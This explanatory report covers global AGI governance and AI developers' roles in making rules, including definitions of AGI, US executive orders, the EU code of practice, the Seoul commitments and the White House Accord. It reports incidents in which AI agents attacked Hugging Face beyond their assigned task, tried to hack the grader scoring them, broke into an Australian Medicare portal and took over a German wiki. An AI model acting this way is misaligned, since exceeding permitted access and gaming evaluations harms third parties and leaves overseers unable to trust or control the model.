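# Global governance of artificial general intelligence and the role of AI developers in shaping it

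## What AGI governance is and who holds power over it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. AGI governance covers the rules, institutions and enforcement that governments, companies and international bodies use to try to control who builds AGI, how they build it and what they may do with it. A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are trying to build AGI. These companies, called frontier developers because they train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, also propose, draft and sign many of the rules that would bind them. Governments could overrule the developers but usually know less about the systems. Both governments and developers depend on chip makers, cloud providers and outside testers.

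### What counts as AGI

There is no agreed test for AGI, and published definitions set different standards. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI by its output, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead define AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They divide human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reading, mathematics and working memory, and measure them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Stronger models have since replaced both, so the scores are a poor guide to AI at the end of 2026, but the method still shows how much judgments about AGI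 depend on the measure chosen. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets an even lower bar, roughly the performance of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

A system that writes software, keeps accounts and drafts contracts better than most professionals, but retains nothing from one week to the next, might well be AGI under OpenAI's Charter. It would fail the ten-part test, because it could score 90% at most. A machine with the all-round abilities of a good graduate would pass that test, but it may still do worse than surgeons, engineers and tax lawyers at their own work, and so fall short of the Charter's definition. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and describe their subject as human-level AI rather than "economy-level" AI.

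Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological testing or the efficiency of learning new skills, and it could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the result is more an illustration than a finding. The political point holds up better, which is that if a law or contract takes effect when AGI arrives, whoever controls the definition of AGI decides when that happens.

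Company heads disagree about that date. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has said he thinks AGI is here, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has called it "not a super useful term", according to CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*. OpenAI's 2026 principles focus less on AGI and more on present-day power than its Charter did, as heise online noted in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

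Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in most domains, though definitions also differ on how capable it must be. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes it as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". *From AGI to ASI* requires a system to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything, which rules out AlphaGo, a program that was superhuman only at the board game Go.

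*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that policy should not use the term "AGI" at all, because a system might threaten national security yet not count as AGI if, for example, it cannot fold clothes. The paper recommends that governments instead watch for three abilities: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and AI research done without people. This seems right for regulation, though "AGI" is still useful for describing what the companies say they are trying to build.

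### "Super Intelligence" as an official American name

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same meaning that an existing statute gives to AI. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* explains that this meaning covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set. The definition is broad enough that it would seem to include spam filters.

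The order's rationale is that today's systems far exceed what anyone envisioned when the old name came into use. Even if that is true, it doesn't make them superintelligent in the sense researchers use. The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?* quotes two critics of the new term. Simon Coghlan, a digital ethics lecturer at the University of Melbourne, objected that it "exaggerates the current capacities of AI", and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called it "just marketing".

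The clash is easiest to see in Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence less than a week before the order. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the proposed ban covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A reader who knows only the federal vocabulary could mistake this for a ban on all recommendation engines. A reader who knows only the bills' definition could make the opposite mistake with CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, which relays the White House's claim that the American and Chinese leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". Agreeing to use the term did not mean they had agreed on anything about machines that surpass humanity.

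The legal damage is small so far. The order changes no statute and places no duty on private parties, as the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026). But it gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could enact. The term is spreading unevenly in public debate. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Tesla's Elon Musk switched to the new name on their earnings calls, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI". Lower-case "superintelligence" is best kept for the older, narrower idea, and the capitalized form for the official American name.

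### Rules, institutions and enforcement

Governance needs rules, an institution that decides whether people have followed them, and penalties for breaking them. OpenAI's 2023 proposal included elements of all three. Any project above a set threshold would be subject to an international authority, which could inspect it, require audits and restrict how widely the developer deployed its system. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need a licence.

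The threshold replaces a test for AGI. It can be a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which further duties apply, or it can be based on compute, the chips and processing used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The House bill to ban superintelligence sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations for its separate pause on advanced AI, and the head of a new department would adjust that figure every year. A regulator can estimate compute before training starts, but compute only loosely tracks ability. Capability tests measure danger more directly, but they cannot be run until there is a system to test.

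Rules also differ in whom they bind. A treaty binds the states that join it. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty opened for signature in September 2024, affects companies only through the measures those states take at home. A domestic law can have effects abroad without other countries' agreement. The European Union's AI Act applies to a developer in California or Beijing that places a model on the European market, so the EU's leverage comes from controlling access to European customers.

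Technical standards are specifications written by expert bodies. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Following it is optional unless a law, contract or customer requires it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to keep, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on the day of the renaming order. However, Arnold & Porter warns that such promises can, over time, shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

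### Who controls what

AI developers control the models, employ the people who know how to make them, and have most of the knowledge about what the models do. They decide what to train, when to release it and, unless the law requires disclosure, what to tell outsiders. In *Our principles*, OpenAI calls itself a much larger force in the world than it was a few years ago, and its *Built for broad benefit* says the companies building the most capable systems should not shape the future alone. These statements are welcome, but they don't give anyone else power over developers' decisions.

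States can use law, export controls and, as a last resort, force. A government can compel a company to hand over documents, forbid a release, stop chips from leaving the country or send police to a data centre. The US government has mostly chosen not to use these powers on developers. In the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and The Standard reports that the order rules out mandatory licences for new models.

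US government officials may preview powerful new models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. The framework is voluntary. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* adds that the National Security Agency will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, so the public cannot check the threshold. A commentary relayed by the news agency IANS in November concluded that until the government can assess advanced systems itself, its strategy will depend on assurances from the companies that build them. This is one commentator's judgement, but the framework's voluntary design gives it some support.

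Chip makers and cloud providers control compute. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for training, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines TSMC needs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out processing in bulk. Rules are easier to apply to so few suppliers, and inspectors can count chips because they are physical objects. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that tracking compute and energy use might make an international authority workable. However, the suppliers are not neutral, because they profit from selling more compute and Google also designs chips and develops AI.

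Outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, but they have only the access they are given. An evaluator who can only query a finished model learns little about how the company trained it or what went wrong during training. To address this, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, committed his company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access close to an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Without such a law, the company can withdraw that access.

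An incident in July 2026 showed how far a developer's control over its own systems can fall short, and it changed that year's debate. Between 11 and 13 July, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, which disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Amodei wrote that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. He said the economic damage was minimal, but gave the episode as one of his two reasons for wanting the whole industry to slow down. His account should be read with some care because he runs a competitor, Anthropic, though he also conceded that similar, less severe incidents had happened there.

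### Why one country's rules may fall short

The Hugging Face intrusion began in one company's test and ended on another company's systems. Such an event can also cross national borders. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines. He offers no calculation for this personal forecast, but if he is even partly right, a failure in a country with lax rules would harm countries with strict ones.

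A company that dislikes one country's law can also train its next model elsewhere, or a foreign rival can build what the law forbids. OpenAI argued in 2023 that the cost of building superintelligence falls each year while the number of groups trying rises, so stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep building. But frontier training also needs enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes it hard to move to another country quickly. For the next few years the United States, home to most of the leading developers and the main chip designer, could probably achieve a good deal alone, though its law would do much less to restrain a Chinese laboratory that already has the chips it needs.

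Developers also fear losing ground. One that spends an extra six months on safety may lose customers and influence to a less careful competitor, and governments think about rival states in much the same way. OpenAI's Charter warned in 2018 that late-stage AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate precautions. A national law can remove the fear of losing ground among the companies it covers, but it cannot do so for companies abroad, which is the main reason people who agree on little else want some form of international coordination.

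Three practical questions follow. What should developers do with their power before and after any law compels them? Which institutions could coordinate states and companies that do not trust one another? And should any one company take the lead in shaping rules for the others?

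## The roles a developer can play in making rules

A developer can obey the rules, supply facts, give advice, help write the text, sign an agreement, or campaign for the outcome it wants. The largest developers play all six roles, sometimes with the same officials in the same week. Problems tend to arise when a company's standing in one role gives it power in another.

| Role | What gives the company influence | Who can overrule it | What goes wrong as the role grows into the next |
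|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of rules | Rules fail if it does not comply, and it can threaten to leave the market | Legislatures, regulators and courts | The regulator relies on the company's own account of whether it complied |
| Source of information | Only the company sees its logs, training runs and unreleased models | Lawmakers who compel disclosure, or outsiders who find out anyway | The company picks the facts that suit the advice it wants to give |
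| Technical adviser | Officials lack staff who can judge the advice | The officials, who can ask someone else | Advice becomes legal text that nobody in government has checked |
| Co-drafter of standards | It knows which wording is workable and which would cost it money | The public body that adopts the text | The company signs up only to what it already does |
| Party to an agreement | A voluntary agreement covers it only if it consents | Lawmakers, who can bind it without its consent | The company cites its promise as a reason not to pass a law |
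| Campaigner | Money, publicity and the prospect of investment | Voters and the people they elect | The company ends up subject to rules it chose for itself |

### The argument from expertise

Developers mostly justify their place in rule-making by what they know. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Good rules need technical knowledge of the systems they govern.
2. Developers hold most of that knowledge.
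3. Therefore developers must take part in making the rules.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and Amodei gives a version of it in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need. He also cites the "Collingridge dilemma", the idea that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic concluded in 2023 and 2024 that detailed AI laws would probably create useless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so it supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

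But a good rule needs more than technical knowledge. An engineer can estimate how often an aircraft engine will fail, but has no special claim to decide what failure rate passengers should have to accept. Similarly, AI developers have no special claim to decide how much risk of an AI-assisted cyberattack the public should bear in exchange for better software.

The second premise is true of only some kinds of knowledge. Developers know far more than anyone else about how they trained a model and what it did in tests, but not necessarily about the harm it causes elsewhere. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, was the first to tell the public about the July attack on Hugging Face's systems. Hospitals and banks know things about their own weak points that no AI company does.

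The main difficulty is that "take part" in the conclusion can mean either informing the people who make the rules or deciding what the rules are. The argument supports the claim that developers must inform the rule-makers, but not that developers may decide the rules, because a government that has heard the facts can make the decision itself. The stronger claim needs a further premise, for example that the developers' knowledge cannot be passed on.

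That premise has some merit. Frontier AI changes within months, a few hundred employees hold much of the know-how, and a regulator who works from written summaries will always be somewhat behind. This supports putting technically skilled people inside the regulator, or the regulator's people inside the company, but it doesn't follow that the company should have the final word.

Amodei's own proposal is modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for risks in four areas: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Companies would supply the model and the facts but would have no vote on its release, although a company that proposes the four areas has already had a good deal of say over what the government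 may examine.

### Can governments buy or build the knowledge?

If developers have influence because governments lack expertise, then governments can reduce that influence by hiring experts. Britain has gone furthest in doing this. Its AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million for 2025–26 and has more than 100 technical staff. The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with much less money. For 2024, Congress allowed its parent agency to spend up to $10 million on it.

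OpenAI said in the autumn of 2026 that it was paying more than $500,000 a day for its models to search old records for signs of misbehaving agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At that rate, OpenAI spends the equivalent of the American institute's 2024 allowance in under three weeks, and of the British institute's annual budget in about six months, on this search alone. The comparison is rough, since the years differ and OpenAI is partly paying for its own chips. Still, neither institute's funding is large for a rich state, so the shortage of official expertise is at least partly a political choice.

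A shortage of skilled staff may, however, limit governments more than a shortage of money. When Australia announced in November 2026 that its own AI Safety Institute would assess models independently, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked "Where are those people in the plan?", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported. Governments can make up for this shortage by authorising private testers, an option Amodei also puts forward. Australian cybersecurity agencies have suggested letting Anthropic and OpenAI train models in Australia so that the government gains "access and influence". This looks like the weakest option, because a government that depends on a company's investment for its access has one more reason not to upset the company.

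None of these methods would reveal what is in a company's private logs. A government can see those only if a law requires the company to share them or the company agrees to. In 2026 Australia had no such law and relied on the company's goodwill.

### Supplying information: the Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases its timeline on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards, tasked with researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it took public and non-public data from the Medicare portal, which is run by the agency Services Australia. OpenAI says it found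 no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first looked at the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The government took nine days from the email's arrival to inform the prime minister's office, which heard about 92 days after the break-in. OpenAI had taken up to 54 of those days to notice the breach and 29 more to send the email.

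Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had delayed its warning because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that it is better to warn people with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

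This last admission is the best evidence for the second premise of the argument from expertise. The victim was a national government with a round-the-clock cyber security centre, and it appears to have missed the break-in completely. But the case is also evidence against leaving disclosure to the people with the knowledge. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that whether to notify was up to them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A company with that discretion can disclose late without breaking any rule, and outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has found nothing or is withholding what it found. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none, which may well be true, but Australians have no way to check.

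OpenAI's conduct could be read more suspiciously in light of an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki site. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Fortune published its article on 7 September, three days before the email to Services Australia. The timing is suggestive but proves little, because OpenAI was already reviewing its old records and says it found the Australian breach that way.

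In a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI defended itself by saying that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. That is a fair description, but it is a weak excuse for a company that helps write the industry's standards. A company also doesn't need a technical standard to know that it should tell a government when its software has broken into the government's computers.

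Australia now plans to take this discretion away from developers. The government accepted 18 recommendations from an official review but has not published the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of the recommendations. They include considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, protecting companies that report promptly, and possibly making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has promised a regulator with "significant penalties" and a bill in 2027.

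Protections for companies that promptly report problems are important because a law that punished every discovery would give companies a reason to stop searching for them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went looking. A sensible law would be lenient with companies that search for problems and report them, and reserve harsh penalties for those that find a problem and don't report it.

### Giving advice: the Security Council briefing

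On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the United Nations Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for international peace and security. France had called the meeting. Other speakers included Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman asked for common standards for measuring frontier models' capabilities and risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and experts could warn each other of threats. Amodei began with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for evaluation systems good enough for states to check each other's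 commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control. Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* adds that he asked for a system to notify countries of serious incidents.

The two lists overlap heavily. Neither man asked the Council for a body with the power to stop their companies, but both said that companies should not settle the matter alone. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes Altman telling the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

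States gave very different answers. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He concluded, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, that international bodies should help countries build their own expertise and should not set up "a global regulatory scheme". Kratsios was arguing that it is too early for such a scheme, but his premise is also the first premise of the argument from expertise, which developers use to claim a role in making the rules.

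Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). France wanted states to write rules together within the UN. Russia instead wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and any talks to rest on consensus and be between governments, which would exclude company heads, according to the Xinhua reporters 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

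The meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development, the Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported in *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. The states mostly ignored the companies' advice, as they were free to do, so in this sense the adviser role worked as it should.

Advisers can influence which questions get asked, even when nobody follows their advice. At the Council's debate on AI in September 2025, the opening briefings came from the UN secretary-general and two academics, Bengio and Yejin Choi, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. A year later, three of the four invited experts ran AI companies. It helped that those three held different views. Delangue, whose company hosts openly available models, said the biggest risk was not powerful AI but "asymmetry", meaning that only a few companies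 and countries have it. He also warned against "fear-based narratives", dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reported. His position suits his business, just as calls for strict testing suit a company that already does a lot of it.

Bengio was the only one of the four who did not run a company. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him urging the public and its governments to reject the companies' claim to be "trapped in a race", an assumption the industry often relies on. Altman partly agreed, telling the Council that OpenAI was not locked in a race and had slowed down on its own before. If so, a company can do some of what it recommends without waiting for a treaty. ABC News pointed out that both companies had released new models within about a week of their calls to slow frontier development. Altman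 also called for fast incident reporting on the same day that Albanese publicly disclosed the Medicare breach.

### Drafting: the European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, but states many of them broadly. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to the most powerful models.

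The Commission assigned the drafting to 13 independent experts, including Bengio. These experts chaired four working groups. Around 1,000 participants signed up, including AI companies, businesses that use their models, academics, campaign groups and copyright holders. They could comment on each of three drafts before the final text, but they had no vote. The model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that this gave the developers an unfair advantage. The Commission justified the workshops essentially on the grounds of expertise, arguing that only the developers could say which measures would work on their systems.

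The first draft of the code, from November 2024, listed six kinds of large-scale risk that a developer would have to assess: cyberattack, chemical and nuclear or similar weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, mass manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The final code specifies four, dropping the separate entries for automated AI research and discrimination. Developers must still consider whether their models pose other serious risks, including to fundamental rights.

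The companies may have caused this, since several had complained that early drafts went beyond the Act, but the chairs could have had their own reasons, such as wanting to keep to dangers that testers know how to measure. Outsiders can compare the drafts to see what changed, but not who changed it or why. A co-drafting process could fix this fairly easily by publishing every change request with the name of whoever made it.

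OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among those that signed the code in the summer of 2025. Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused altogether. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. The first complaint is a bit odd, because a company that rejects the code has to work out for itself how to satisfy the Act, which is even less certain. The second is more serious, because if unelected experts and interested parties can add duties that legislators left out, they are making law. But the code is voluntary, so Meta could refuse to sign it, and refusing did not release Meta from the Act.

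Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This makes signing the code more valuable. Signatories can show compliance by following the code, and the Commission has said it will focus on checking that they do. It may also consider a company's commitments when setting a fine. A company that has not signed must show compliance by other means and can expect more questions. But a developer that signed the code and then ignored it would still be in breach of the law, and its written commitments would make the Commission's case easier.

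The European arrangement is the best answer so far to the worry about drafting. Companies influenced the text, perhaps too much, but a public authority appointed the drafters, approved the result and can punish companies that fall short.

### A forum of companies only

The Frontier Model Forum has no such authority above it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 as an industry-funded non-profit, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only companies can be members. Governments, academics and campaign groups may work with it, but they have no vote. The forum publishes guidance on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and it pays for safety research. In 2025, its members also agreed to share information with each other about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models.

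There is a good case for such a forum. Competitors who find the same flaw in their models should be able to tell each other quickly, and engineers can agree on a testing method much faster than diplomats can. The forum's guidance is also voluntary.

The forum's guidance could become the standard anyway, because an understaffed regulator will be tempted to copy whatever already exists. The companies would then have drafted the rule alone, which is worse than anything Meta alleged about the European code. Sharing information among members also does not help outsiders. Services Australia would not have learned that it had an intruder from a warning OpenAI sent to Google. Governments should treat the forum's documents as industry submissions, which are useful and often well informed, and look for someone with no stake in the outcome to check them.

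### Signing and campaigning

A company must consent to an agreement to become party to it, so it can hold out for easier terms, which it cannot do when it is merely subject to a law. Meta, for example, refused Europe's detailed code in 2025 but signed the voluntary White House accord in September 2026. The accord is one page long and, according to the report that IANS relayed, asks companies for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems. One company's choices are weak evidence, particularly when a different government was asking each time, but they are what one would expect if companies prefer promises they can break with few consequences.

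Developers are most open about wanting something when they campaign for laws. Anthropic supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, Amodei writes, and it has published its own bill on testing frontier models, which it plans to give "substantial financial backing". Companies are entitled to argue for laws like anyone else, and a developer that asks for binding rules on itself is surely preferable to one that opposes them all. But the developer campaigning for a law is often also the main source of expert evidence on it, so a legislator who wants to know whether Anthropic's proposed tests would work will probably end up asking people at Anthropic.

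The Australian inquiry shows how easily a developer can play several roles at once. OpenAI was both the subject of a possible new law and the only party able to say what its agents had done. Kwon also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, and welcomed mandatory reporting. In written submissions to the same committee, OpenAI and Anthropic argued that Australia would need to change its copyright law if it wanted companies to build data centres and train models locally. Groups representing copyright holders dispute this, and the government has refused to exempt the companies.

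All of these statements could be sincere, but they do not deserve the same weight. The committee had little choice but to rely on OpenAI for the facts of the breach, but it had no reason to do so for copyright policy, which authors and publishers know just as much about and where they have at least as much to lose. Legislators can protect themselves by asking which role a company is speaking in and whether anyone else could answer their question. If nobody else can, they should require the company to answer and have someone check what it says.

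## Voluntary commitments and outside checks on them

Companies keep many voluntary commitments even though they can break them without breaking the law. They are more likely to keep a commitment when it is published, its wording is precise enough for a reader to tell when the company has broken it, outsiders can see what the company actually does, and a breach would lose the company money, customers or staff, or lead to a court case.

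The conditions depend on one another. Nobody can clearly break a promise to "take biosecurity seriously", so there is little point in publishing it or sending in inspectors. If a company promises to test every model for help with biological weapons before release and then doesn't, the public will find out only if a tester, a regulator or an employee is in a position to tell them. Frontier developers generally publish their promises, but some are worded more precisely than others, and both outside observation and the consequences for breaking them are weak.

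### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and a few more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

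This is about as strong as a voluntary promise gets, but each company set its own thresholds and could set them too high to ever be reached. The deadline was more useful because anyone could check whether a company had met it. The outside evaluator METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks by March 2025, so a good number of signatories had missed the deadline. xAI had only a draft ready for Paris. It promised a final version within three months and took about six.

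The commitments on openness were vaguer and led to a dispute over whether Google had kept them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, in March 2025 but did not publish safety documentation for it until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaching what it had agreed in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The Seoul signatories had not appointed anyone to decide who was right, and Google faced few consequences beyond some bad publicity.

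### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a more specific promise before the Seoul summit in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which defined levels of dangerous ability and the protections each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI policy research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Other leading developers then released similar policies.

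The policy affected at least one release. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first Anthropic model to trigger the third level of protections, after evaluators found that it might help novices make biological weapons. No American law required those protections. The article is nonetheless an attack on Anthropic for loosening its promises, and that criticism grew much stronger nine months later.

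On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer commits it to pause when safeguards are inadequate if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company now publishes regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safety measures. GovAI describes the main justification as a collective action problem, because catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. If Anthropic stopped alone, it would fall behind as the others carried on, and the world might be no safer with less careful companies in the lead.

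Each of these steps is plausible, but together they only cover risks that a rival would create anyway. The break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare came from OpenAI's agents doing OpenAI's work, and the company could have prevented both by holding those agents back, whatever its rivals were doing. Anthropic also knew it had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and a promise to stop even when stopping hurts the company is not worth much if the company can withdraw it for that reason.

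In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly, which is better than keeping the old wording and quietly reinterpreting it when a model crossed the line. The change also means that Anthropic's published promise probably now matches what it would do.

The old pledge was precise and public, but no outsider had the ongoing access needed to check it. By the end, breaking it arguably carried some legal risk, because since January 2026 California has been able to fine large developers up to $1 million for failing to follow their own published safety frameworks. But a company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so the law holds a developer only to its current promise, even if people relied on an earlier one.

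### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "Super Intelligence" in the broad official sense, is the newest of these promises. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

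1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack into systems or access them "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
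3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which oversees the work, receives the reports from both sets of checkers and ensures that the company acts on them.

The reports therefore go only to the company's own board. In the quoted text, the companies do not promise to publish them or send them to a government. A board's power to dismiss the chief executive is real in some companies, but it is weak at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

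The wording is also loose. The companies agreed to "robust" controls without defining the term, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor and agree with that auditor on what to test. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards, which may eventually fill some of these gaps, although the companies would be setting those standards by themselves.

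Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. He also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not say how it would work.

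Developers that break their commitments might be penalized under ordinary consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it was already investigating the AI industry when the six signed. It could act against a developer that advertised an independent audit and never commissioned one, but probably not against one that hired a friendly auditor to do a narrow audit, because that developer would have done what it promised.

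The Accord still has some value. It commits Meta and xAI to outside assessment in principle, although both had rejected most or all of Europe's code of practice. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But the Accord leaves out important companies. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting and did not sign.

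### Scoring companies against their promises

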